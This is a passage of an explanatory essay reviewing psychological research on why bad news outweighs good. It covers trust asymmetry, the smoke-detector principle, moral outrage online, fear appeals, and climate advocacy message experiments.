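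A single bad event moved trust about twice as far as a single good one, but a bad policy moved it little or no further than a good policy, even for nuclear power, an industry that people disliked. Single bad events also outweighed single good ones in the pharmaceutical industry, so prior dislike cannot fully explain the asymmetry.

Two other experiments found the asymmetry outside the area of controversial technologies. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about how managers communicate risks at work. A lack of communication lowered the nurses' trust in risk management more than open communication raised it.

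The second experiment, *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* (Liang, 2026), measured generalised trust, which is trust in most people rather than in those who manage a risk. Liang randomly assigned 1,973 people in China to read about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed his oil every day, to read about a restaurant manager who had not changed the oil for a long time, or to read nothing. They then said how far they agreed that most people in society can be trusted. The story about the honest seller raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations, and the one about the dishonest manager lowered it by 0.43. This design is better than Slovic's in one respect, because Liang compared the trust of people who had read different stories instead of asking them to predict how their trust would change.

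The participants were mostly young and well educated, and Liang assumed, without measuring, that the two stories were equally strong. He also tested whether the bias is weaker when people think of themselves as part of a group. Before the stories, some participants described what they had in common with family and friends, and others described how they differed from them. This made no significant difference to the bias.

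The evidence therefore still supports a trust asymmetry for single incidents. A scandal reduces trust more than one success raises it, particularly among people who have not made up their minds. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that bad news of any kind outweighs good news of any kind. That claim fails for policies and for things people like, and an openly admitted mistake can reduce trust only slightly. The tendency to believe claims about hazards is a separate, small effect, but it has better support in one respect, because it appeared when the facts were identical.

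The difference between events and policies may be the most useful result for an advocate with good news. One rescued patient is an event, and one avoidable death will probably outweigh it. A twenty-year fall in deaths covers thousands of cases and is more like a policy, so bad news may not outweigh it as easily, though researchers have not yet tested trends.

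## Why harm weighs more than benefit

Bad news has a clear advantage on some websites and none on others, and single scandals outweigh single successes more reliably than bad policies outweigh good ones. The effect would probably vary less if it were a fixed instinct. Rozin and Royzman traced negativity bias partly to innate predispositions and partly to experience, and other researchers have proposed more specific causes, four of which are listed in the table. Several may be right at once, but each implies that bad news should lose its advantage under different conditions.

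| Explanation | Why bad news weighs more | When it should lose its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs of error | Missing a danger costs more than a false alarm | When precautions cost as much as the danger |
| Information | Bad events are rarer and more varied | When bad events are common or all alike |
| Inferred motive | People think better of someone who warns them | When everybody warns, or the person warning stands to gain |
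| Moral judgement | People blame harm more than they praise benefit | When nobody is responsible for the harm |

### The cost of a mistake

Designers of smoke detectors accept many false alarms over burnt toast to avoid missing one fire, which could kill someone. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that evolution has set the body's defences in the same way. Fear, pain and coughing do little harm compared with the harm they can prevent, so people often have them when nothing is wrong.

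The rule behind this is easy to derive. Let p be the probability that a danger is real. A person who warns makes a mistake only if there is no danger, so the expected cost of warning is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). A person who stays silent makes a mistake only if there is one, so the expected cost of silence is p × C(miss). Warning is cheaper when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

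p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, warning and staying silent do equal harm on average when the probability of the threat is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. In 100 such cases, a person who always warns gives about 99 false alarms, and a person who never warns has about one miss, which does the same total harm. At any higher probability, warning does less harm on average, even though most warnings will be false when the probability is below 50%.

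Nesse gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, and an attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99% of escapes will be false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all the animal's escapes, but the share is lower if some noises carry a higher chance of a lion. For example, if half of the noises that make it run carry a 1% chance and the other half a 21% chance, 89% of its escapes will be false alarms.

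The rule can justify acting against a danger without believing it is likely. An animal can run from a noise that is almost certainly the wind, and a government can stockpile vaccine against an epidemic it does not expect. But in experiments by Fessler and his colleagues, Americans rated claims about hazards as more likely to be true than claims about benefits, which the rule does not justify. An honest advocate who follows the rule would say that the danger is unlikely and the precaution is a small burden.

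The threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm does, including any lost trust in the warner. In the nuclear plant experiments, people forgave one false alarm. Suppose they ignore true warnings after hearing several, and this raises the harm from each further false alarm from 1 to 11. The threshold then rises from 1% to 10%. Nesse points out that better information can also reduce the harm from false alarms. If the animal can tell lions from wind more accurately, it can run less often without being in more danger.

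At the other extreme, if a miss is 999,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one in a million. As the harm from a miss grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and the rule becomes the same as Hans Jonas's priority for the prophecy of doom and has the same weakness.

If the unequal consequences of mistakes were the whole explanation, people should attend to danger in particular, not to everything unpleasant. In the Upworthy headlines, sad words increased clicks and frightening words reduced them, which does not fit this prediction well. However, a reader who skips a frightening headline on an entertainment site risks very little, so the site is a poor test of how people respond to danger.

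### How much an event tells people

Rare events carry more information than common ones, so someone who gives them more weight may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a well-run plant passes its annual inspection 99% of the time, a badly run one passes 90% of the time, and a resident thinks the local plant is equally likely to be either. If it passes, the probability that it is well run rises from 50% to 52%. If it fails, the probability falls to 9%. After one failure, the plant would need 25 passes in a row to bring the resident's estimate back above 50%. In this invented example, a failure lowers trust far more than a pass raises it, even though the resident reasons without bias.

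People also seem to give rare events more weight than this reasoning justifies. Shin and Niv (2021), in *Biased evaluations emerge from inferring hidden causes*, propose that people group events by what they think caused them and then judge by the causes. If a new neighbour is kind eight times and rude twice, and each kind act counts as +1 and each rude one as −1, the average is +0.6. But someone might attribute all eight kind acts to good manners, one rude act to a bad temper and the other to a dislike of children. The average over those three causes is −0.33, so the neighbour makes a bad impression despite being kind most of the time.

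Shin and Niv tested the idea in eight experiments, in which people watched a series of social or non-social behaviours and estimated the average. Their estimates leaned towards the rarer kind of behaviour when they judged at the end, but not when they kept a running estimate. Advocates and journalists usually ask the public for an overall judgement, such as whether the world is getting better. A chart that updates every year is closer to a running estimate, which may be part of its value.

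Unkelbach, Koch and Alves (2021), in *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias*, argue that negative information usually has the advantage because it is less frequent and more diverse, and that the same explanation accounts for positivity biases. The psychology magazine In-Mind adds that people remember unusual items better. It also describes how to test whether rarity or an evolved bias is responsible, by making good information the rarer kind and seeing whether it then has the greater effect.

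If rarity matters this much, alarming messages should lose force as they become more common. The fiftieth warning about melting ice fits a cause the audience already has in mind, while news that a disease has disappeared from a country may be the only story of its kind that year. But when deaths fall steadily, each year's figure resembles the last, so people may count twenty of them as one piece of good news.

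### What people infer about the messenger

People judge the person who brings the news as well as the news. Someone who mentions a danger can seem well informed or concerned for others, while someone who says all is well can seem to be selling something. Boyer and Parren tested part of this in five experiments with Americans recruited online (*Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, 2015). Participants read pairs of product descriptions, supposedly by two employees, that differed in one important sentence. For a trek in the Amazon, one employee warned of leeches that cause serious burns and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers.

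In the first experiment, 73% thought the employee who mentioned the leeches was more competent, and 22% chose the other employee. For a computer program that might damage a hard disk, the split was 69% to 26%, and for a stew that might turn bitter it was 56% to 41%. The researchers compared these numbers with a one-in-three chance because people could also answer "don't know". Hardly anyone did, so 50% is a fairer comparison, and against it the stew result is weak.

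In the next experiment, the second employee instead said something unpleasant but harmless, such as a complaint that the program's manual was complicated. Participants still preferred the employee who gave a warning, by similar margins. In a third experiment, they had no clear preference when the warning seemed to describe hardly more danger than the complaint. The preference therefore depended on perceived danger rather than unpleasantness in general, as the smoke-detector explanation would suggest.

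Warnings improved a source's standing only when people compared it with another source. When people read one description at a time, they rated the first one they saw as equally useful with or without a warning (5.4 and 5.5 out of 7). People who gave warnings also seemed less pleasant, and overall they did not seem more honest. An expert in a television debate may gain from being the one who mentions the danger, but a charity that sends out the same warning as ten others probably gains little.

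Boyer and Parren did not test whether people who offer reassurance seem to be selling something. All the employees in their study worked for companies with products to sell, and some simply left out the warning. A better test would attribute the same reassurance to either the manufacturer or a regulator with no stake in the product, and the same warning to either a scientist or a charity using it to raise money. If inferred motives matter, the manufacturer should be less persuasive than the regulator, and the charity less persuasive than the scientist.

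Boyer and Parren also speculate that people seldom check warnings, so someone whose warnings are wrong can keep a reputation for competence. For example, people who are told that pressing a certain key will erase their disk are unlikely to press it to find out. But they test a reassurance every time they do what it says is safe.

### Blame and praise

Harm also weighs more in moral judgement. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In the first, his vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman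 had harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said he had helped the environment intentionally.

Knobe then asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he did so intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said the same. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

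*Norms and the Knobe effect* (2011) reports that follow-up studies found the same pattern in children as young as four and in other languages and cultures. Philosophers still disagree about the cause, and the review *The Knobe Effect* divides their accounts into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that do not. The information explanation may explain part of the effect. Most people would hesitate to do harm they could foresee, so the chairman's indifference to harm reveals something unusual about him, whereas almost anyone would accept a benefit that required no sacrifice.

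A company that claims its product has benefits is in much the same position as the chairman. If people think it is acting for profit, it may get little credit for the lives its product saves and nearly full blame for any side effects it foresaw. The experiments measured praise for the chairman, not how much people valued the cleaner environment, so they do not show that the public ignores benefits. The findings also apply only when somebody is to blame, so an advocate who warns about an asteroid cannot use this asymmetry.

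### Outrage online

Moral anger gives people a reason to pass a message on. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones, such as "hate". Each additional word of this kind in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets.

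Whether positive or negative emotion spread more depended on the topic. On climate change, each negative moral-emotional word was associated with 31% more retweets, while positive ones made no clear difference. On same-sex marriage, where most tweets were celebratory, each positive word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. Moral emotion seems to have mattered more than whether the news was bad. Sad words were associated with fewer retweets on all three topics, although they had drawn more clicks at Upworthy.

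Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original tweets, then applied the method to six other sets. Moral-emotional words correlated with more sharing in only two of the six, on Covid-19 and on the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 American election. With the original study's controls, only the Mueller result remained. Burton and colleagues also found that the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet correlated with more sharing in four of the six sets. In five, it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. These letters have no plausible effect on sharing, so a correlation in a huge set of tweets can easily be meaningless.

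Brady, Rathje and colleagues, the original team, replied with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). In a preregistered replication on 849,266 tweets, they found 15% more retweets per moral-emotional word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found a 12% increase, with a range of 6% to 19%. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (2025), Cheng, Rice and colleagues used a language model to code the nine disputed datasets and found that moral content was associated with more retweets in seven of them. Their work is still in progress, and they tested moral content in general, separately from moral-emotional words, so their results support a related but slightly different claim.

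The pooled estimate makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke, but it does not fully answer the objection about X, Y and Z. If popular accounts write in a more moral style, that would show up in all 27 studies. Experiments deal with this problem better, and in those reported by Brady and Van Bavel (2025) in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, moral-emotional language affected whether people meant to share a message. People who shared such messages seemed more committed to their own side, but the other side thought them less open-minded and less worth talking to.

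*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes one explanation for the effect, the motivation–attention–design model. In this model, people share moral-emotional messages to reinforce their group's identity, these messages attract attention, and likes and algorithms amplify both tendencies. The group-identity motive would help explain why negative articles about politicians from the opposing side were so popular in Watson and colleagues' study of newspapers.

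Messages that are shared more also don't necessarily get more people to help. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, collected nearly 1.3 million posts that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Petitions whose posts expressed more outrage got more likes and reposts, but no more signatures. Petitions whose posts used more language about acting, about "we" and "us", or about helping others got more signatures, but hardly any more likes or reposts. The petitions supported different causes, so the wording may not have produced the signatures. Still, a campaign that chose its wording by counting reposts would have favoured outrage over the language associated with more signatures.

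### Problems that seem not to shrink

People can also miss progress because their idea of the problem widens as the problem shrinks. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range, while for others that share fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

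As blue dots became rarer, students became looser about what counted as blue. This happened even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were asked to be consistent and offered $10 if they were among the five who did best. When blue dots became more common, students became stricter.

The researchers found the same thing with more serious judgements. In one study, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. As threatening faces became rarer, students began to see neutral faces as threats. In another, people acting as ethics board reviewers read 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected ambiguous ones they would have accepted earlier.

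This could hide real progress. Suppose factory inspectors find 200 serious safety breaches and 100 borderline ones in one year, and 80 serious and 100 borderline ones ten years later. Serious breaches have fallen by 60%. But if the inspectors have begun to record borderline breaches as serious, the recorded number of serious breaches falls by only 10%, from 200 to 180.

Widening a category is sometimes sensible. A hospital that has eliminated deaths from wrong drugs should start worrying about wrong doses. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether people have been right to broaden ideas such as bullying and trauma. Their experiments were small, and judgements changed much more for ambiguous cases than for clear ones. Rarity can also narrow a category, as people who search pictures for rare targets tend to become stricter about what counts as one. The effect is not a negativity bias,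 because it also occurred when people judged whether dots were blue.

Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work on a problem may fail to recognise their own success. This would explain some of the honest doubt about progress among campaigners who see only the cases that remain. It also makes complacency less of a worry, since supporters who can't see progress have little reason to relax, but they may decide that nothing works and leave. Asking people to be consistent did not help in the laboratory, so organisations probably need to write down a definition and use it to count both old and new cases.

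### Numbers too large to feel

Under the smoke-detector rule, a larger danger deserves a response at a lower probability. People's feelings only partly follow this rule. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, asked why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one stranger have repeatedly ignored genocide. He attributes this to psychic numbing, in which feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. He argues that people's sensitivity declines as numbers rise, even though saving a million lives is worth a million times as much as saving one if all lives are equally valuable. Sensitivity to brightness and loudness declines in the same way, so a candle makes more difference in a dark room than in a bright one.

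People also respond to the proportion of those at risk who can be saved. According to the Australian Psychological Society, people were more willing to send aid that would save 1,500 refugees when the camp held 11,000 than when it held 250,000. A campaign that stresses the scale of a disaster can therefore make each contribution seem less worthwhile.

Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but wrote of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." News coverage of Darfur, the region of Sudan where militias were killing hundreds of thousands of people, did not make up for this inability. The three main American networks gave Darfur a total of 26 minutes on their nightly news in all of 2004.

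If feeling grows with the logarithm of the number of deaths, it can depart far from the error-cost rule. A disaster that kills a million people would feel only twice as bad as one that kills a thousand. If the precautions cost the same, the rule justifies acting against the larger disaster at about a thousandth of the probability required for the smaller one, but someone guided by feeling would act only at about half the probability required for the smaller one. The true relationship between deaths and feeling is uncertain, and Slovic wrote that the psychological account needed more testing.

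He concluded that people cannot rely on moral feeling to stop mass killing and need laws and institutions that commit them to respond. He thought the 1948 Genocide Convention had failed to do this. Vivid stories about one victim can still move people, but they work as well for a small disaster as for a huge one. An advocate who warns of a danger to billions can't expect a response in proportion to that number. Human extinction may be an exception if people think of it as one loss rather than eight billion deaths.

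## Whether alarm leads people to act

Advocates need people to act on a danger as well as fear it. Some experiments measure intentions, such as a promise to attend a march. Others measure easy acts, such as agreeing to share a post, or more demanding ones, such as giving money, writing to a politician or spending time on a tedious task. A message can increase one of these without increasing another, and researchers have measured intentions far more often than demanding acts.

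### Witte's model

A fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour by frightening its audience. Psychologists suspected early on that it could backfire. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953 how some people made anxious by a message avoided thinking about the topic, some became hostile to the person giving the warning, and others forgot the message or played down the threat.

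Later researchers had to explain why fear sometimes has these effects and sometimes leads people to protect themselves. In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed that people respond to a warning in two ways, by trying to control the danger and by trying to control their fear. The communication researcher Kim Witte built on this in 1992 with the extended parallel process model, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* credits with bringing fear back into the theory of fear appeals. A flood warning illustrates the steps:

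1. People judge the threat. They ask how bad a flood would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach their own house (susceptibility). Someone who lives on a hill loses interest here.
2. If the threat seems both serious and likely, people become afraid, and this makes them consider what they can do.
3. They judge the remedy. They ask whether sandbags keep water out (response efficacy) and whether they can get hold of sandbags and lift them (self-efficacy).
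4. If the answer to both questions is yes, they try to control the danger, and they put out the sandbags.
5. If the answer to either is no, they try to control the fear instead. They may deny that the river will rise, avoid the news or get angry with the person who warned them.

If the model is right, the same frightening message can lead one household to act and another to deny the risk. An efficacy message supplies what people need at the third step. Witte and Allen, in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), combined earlier experiments and concluded that behaviour changed most when strong fear was paired with a high-efficacy message. They also found that fear appeals provoked avoidance and resistance as well as acceptance.

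The model fits personal dangers better than shared ones. Sandbags protect a house whatever the neighbours do, but one signature on a petition achieves little unless many other people sign. People asked to join a campaign therefore have to believe that the remedy works, that they can carry it out, and that enough others will take part.

### Whether fear works without a remedy

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who saw a more frightening message scored on average 0.29 standard deviations higher than people who saw a milder message or none. The average person who saw the frightening message therefore scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

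Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when the message included a statement that the advice works or that people can follow it, and 0.21 when it did not. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. Their results support a mild version of Witte's model, in which a remedy makes fear more effective, and contradict a strict version, in which fear without a remedy does harm.

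The 21 samples that allowed a comparison showed no difference between highly and moderately frightening messages (-0.05). On this evidence, an advocate whose audience already takes a danger seriously would gain little by making the next message more frightening.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that independently varied threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and found six. Efficacy here means people's belief that they can act effectively against the threat. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).

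Telling people that an action works made no difference unless they also thought they had something to fear. This gives some support to people who lead with danger, and it fits Al Gore's remark that nobody is interested in solutions without a problem. It suggests that an audience that has never heard of a danger needs an alarming message as well as one saying that the action works.

The two analyses agree that fear works when people have a remedy. They disagree about fear without one, which had a small effect in the larger analysis and none in the smaller. There are several possible reasons:

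- **Outcomes.** Tannenbaum and colleagues mixed attitudes and intentions with behaviour, while Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, which is harder to change.
- **Comparisons.** Where a study had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred the one that saw no message. Some of the effect may therefore come from what the message told people rather than from the fear. Peters and colleagues avoided this by requiring each study to vary the two ingredients separately.
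- **Size.** Six studies can easily miss an effect as small as 0.21, so the smaller analysis is weak evidence that fear alone does nothing.

A fourth possible reason is that some researchers create low efficacy by telling people that the advice does not work, while others leave the subject out. People who are told nothing can rely on what they already believe. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated these cases in an analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. They found that fear appeals did no worse when the message cast doubt on the advice, so this explanation looks weak.

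Bigsby and Albarracín also found that fear appeals influenced intentions and behaviour more when they said that the recommended action works, but not when they said that the audience was able to do it. This conflicts with Witte's model, which requires both beliefs. The reason may be that people are hard to convince of their own abilities. Sheeran and colleagues had earlier analysed interventions that succeeded in raising people's beliefs. Those that raised both beliefs had an effect of 0.98, against 0.38 for those that raised only the belief that the action works, although each figure rests on seven or eight studies. Organisers may do better to help new volunteers through their first phone call than to tell them in a leaflet that they can do it.

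### Fear and actual behaviour

The evidence that fear works is weaker for behaviour than for attitudes and intentions. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, messages that stressed only how severe a danger was improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could have been anywhere from -0.08 to 0.42, so there may have been none. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did change behaviour, with a range of 0.24 to 0.63. This is a problem for advocates who warn about distant dangers, because they can describe severity much more easily than personal risk.

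*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people were vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccine uptake was the same in both groups.

Warnings frighten drivers but may not change how they drive. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing threatening messages and feeling fear. But in the 27 samples on driving safety that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero.

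Fear appeals do not backfire on average, but individual messages may. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of children with diseases that vaccines prevent. The pictures increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Researchers have continued to disagree about how common such cases are. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues later concluded that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and several teams published replies.

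Most of this research has limited value for people who want to organise a movement. The messages usually concerned personal health, and only 13 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples dealt with the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the range was 0.02 to 0.45. About four-fifths of all the samples measured the outcome on the same day. Fear appeals also had about twice the effect on one-off behaviour, such as getting a vaccine, as on repeated behaviour (0.43 against 0.21). Fear may therefore work better for persuading people to sign a petition than for keeping them in a movement. The experimenters also compared more fear with less fear, not with good news.

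### The gloomy message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, did compare an alarming message with others. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. The gloomy message had pictures of disasters and told readers that people who worried about polar bears and melting glaciers were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The researchers then measured four outcomes:

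- belief in climate change, on a scale from 0 to 100
- support for nine climate policies, such as a carbon tax, on the same scale
- willingness to share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy
- work on a tedious task that paid for real trees.

In the task, people searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they finished paid for one tree, up to a maximum of eight. About half of the participants finished all eight pages.

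The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, the most of the 11 messages. This fits the popularity of negative articles on social media, although here people were sharing a practical tip rather than the bad news. But the gloomy message also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted.

No message increased tree planting, and four appeared to reduce it. Those four also took the longest to complete, so people may have been losing patience by the time they reached the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, some of the reductions remained, and five messages, not including the gloomy one, seemed to increase planting. The researchers also suggest that messages about terrible consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. Witte's model predicts this, but nobody measured whether participants felt that way.

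The effect on policy support depended on what people already believed. The gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people who started between 0 and about 65 on the belief scale, which includes the undecided as well as sceptics. Yet it made even sceptics more willing to share the tip. The message seems to have made many undecided people less supportive of the policies, although in theory bad news should influence this group most.

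This result is less certain than the average effects. The researchers estimated participants' prior beliefs with a statistical model instead of asking about them. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, so relatively few participants were sceptics.

Other messages had much smaller effects. The message that increased belief most made climate change feel closer to home, and it added 2.3 points out of 100. The message that increased policy support most asked people to write a letter to a child, and it added 2.6. In a related experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results among American participants. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming that no message would work. Advocates' confidence that alarm or hope leads people to act may therefore be unreliable without a test.

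### Seventeen messages about climate advocacy

To study mobilisation rather than a private act such as planting trees, Goldwert, Constantino, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or to a control video on tying knots. Participants could then make pledges, take small actions online, write a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative, and donate money that the researchers supplied.

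The people who watched the knots video provide a baseline for each outcome:

| What people did after the knots video | Share |
|---|---|
| Pledged to leave banks that invest in fossil fuels | 73% |
| Pledged to support climate-friendly politicians | 68% |
| Pledged to attend climate marches | 65% |
| Donated to an environmental organisation | 49% |
| Wrote to their representative | 41% |
| Said they had joined a climate newsletter | 22% |
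| Said they had signed a petition | 19% |
| Agreed to share a climate video | 16% |

Pledges are a poor guide to action. Two-thirds of these Americans pledged to march, but moments later only about a fifth said they had signed a petition. Letters and donations were more common than acts that took less effort, perhaps because people could write or donate without leaving the survey or showing their views to friends.

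Messages that did well on one outcome did not always do well on another:

| Message | Main result |
|---|---|
| Collective action works, and taking part makes people happier | Public advocacy up 10 points and political advocacy up 6, the largest increases |
| Climate change is defiling America's pure and sacred nature | Financial advocacy up 6 points, and the largest increase in donations |
| Protecting nature is patriotic and preserves the American way of life | Largest increase in letters to representatives |
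| Climate change is frightening and unjust, but solutions exist | Less effective than the top messages |
| Climate action also brings jobs and better health | No different from the knots video |
| Americans share the guilt for past emissions | No different from the knots video |

The message at the top of the table is an efficacy message with a benefit claim added. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplementary materials, people answered whether actions such as marching or donating help to fight climate change, then saw evidence that they do. One example was the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign that the message credited with advancing climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act. People also watched a video about the energy of climate marches and described a friendship they had made, or might make, through activism.

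Follow-up experiments suggested that combining evidence that action works with the promise of good feelings was more effective than using either alone. The 10-point gain in public advocacy, however, came from a mixture of easy acts, such as joining a newsletter or sharing a video, and promises to march or to talk about climate change.

An alarming message increased donations the most, by 7% of the maximum amount, which complicates the case for hopeful messages. It described polluted air in the Great Smoky Mountains, a geyser that might dry up and giant sequoias burning, and asked people how disgusted they felt. It then urged them to fight to keep the country's natural wonders pure. It was also one of the few messages that had an effect on Republicans. But unlike an ordinary warning, it appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals, so the appeal to purity may have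 mattered more than the alarm.

The patriotic message also described a threat, this time to the American way of life. It increased the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which would raise the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. These two results are the best in the study for actions that take effort. They suggest that a warning can lead people to act when it also gives them a reason to see the cause as their own.

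The message about benefits to jobs and health had no measurable effect, so good news does not always work. Guilt did no better. Another large comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, a popular approach first promoted by the oil company BP, also failed to change behaviour. None of the 17 messages was a plain progress report, which other experimenters have tested separately.

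Goldwert and colleagues contacted everyone again two weeks later, and about a quarter replied. They found no differences between people who had seen a message and people who had watched the knots video. The smaller sample could have missed a modest effect, but the study provides no evidence that any message had a lasting effect, so a campaign would probably have to ask people to act immediately. People also did less as the list of requests went on, so a campaign should put its most important request first.

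The participants were also paid to take the survey, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first. The message that most increased letter writing raised it by only about a seventh. That could not make up for the 50% lead in attention that the alarming message had in the invented campaign, but it could make up for the 7% lead estimated from Upworthy's headlines.

### Imagined futures and hopeful endings

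Advocates also describe the future, either as a disaster to avoid or as something worth working for. One exercise in the 63-country experiment began with a forecast of giant wildfires and severe shortages of food and water. People then imagined themselves in 2030 and wrote a letter to their present selves about what they should do. The exercise strengthened belief in climate change even among sceptics, and it increased policy support among people who already believed in it at least moderately.

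The forecast resembled the gloomy message, which reduced support among less convinced people. A likely difference is that the letter gave each person a part to play, while the gloomy message only asked them to rate their emotions before and after reading it. However, the two also differed in length, wording and pictures, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

The exercise that raised policy support most was more hopeful. People wrote a letter for a young child to read as an adult in 2055, describing what they had done to leave behind a healthy planet. It increased policy support among people at nearly every level of initial belief, but it was one of the four exercises that appeared to reduce tree planting. When Goldwert and colleagues used it with Americans, it increased financial advocacy but not political advocacy. Imagining a good future seems to increase the support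 people express more reliably than the effort they make.

A common compromise is to give the bad news and end on a hopeful note, but the evidence for this is not encouraging. One message in the American study said that burning fossil fuels would cause millions of deaths, then ended by stressing what individuals and groups could do about it. It seemed to increase financial advocacy slightly, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The message that combined fear and injustice with solutions was also less effective than the best-performing messages.

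The most successful efficacy message described effective action throughout. This suggests that one hopeful paragraph after several about disaster may not persuade people that they can make a difference. But none of these studies tested the same message with different endings, so the endings may not be why those messages were less successful.

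## Whether news of progress makes people do less

Advocates who keep quiet about progress expect people to do less about a danger when they hear it is shrinking. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested this with the news that global carbon emissions had not grown in 2014, the kind of news that worried Deep Green Resistance. Their results are still the best experimental support for keeping quiet, though a larger test has since failed to find the same effect.

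### The emissions message

Hornsey and Fielding first surveyed 574 people. Those who felt distressed about climate change were much more motivated to help limit it, and felt more able to do so. Hope had a much weaker link to both. Distress may drive people to act, but campaigners may also be more distressed than other people because they read more about the problem.

In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message stressed that emissions had been flat for the first time in 40 years. The pessimistic one presented the same year as a failure, because there was "again no reduction in emission levels".

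People who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves than people who read the pessimistic one. They were also less distressed, and so less motivated to help. The optimistic message did not make people feel more able to make a difference, although its defenders had hoped it would. The pessimistic message did not make people feel helpless.

These differences are all between the optimistic message and the pessimistic one, so they could mean that good news lowers motivation, that bad news raises it, or both. Hornsey and Fielding describe the optimistic message as "less successful in increasing" motivation, which does not mean that its readers became less motivated than before.

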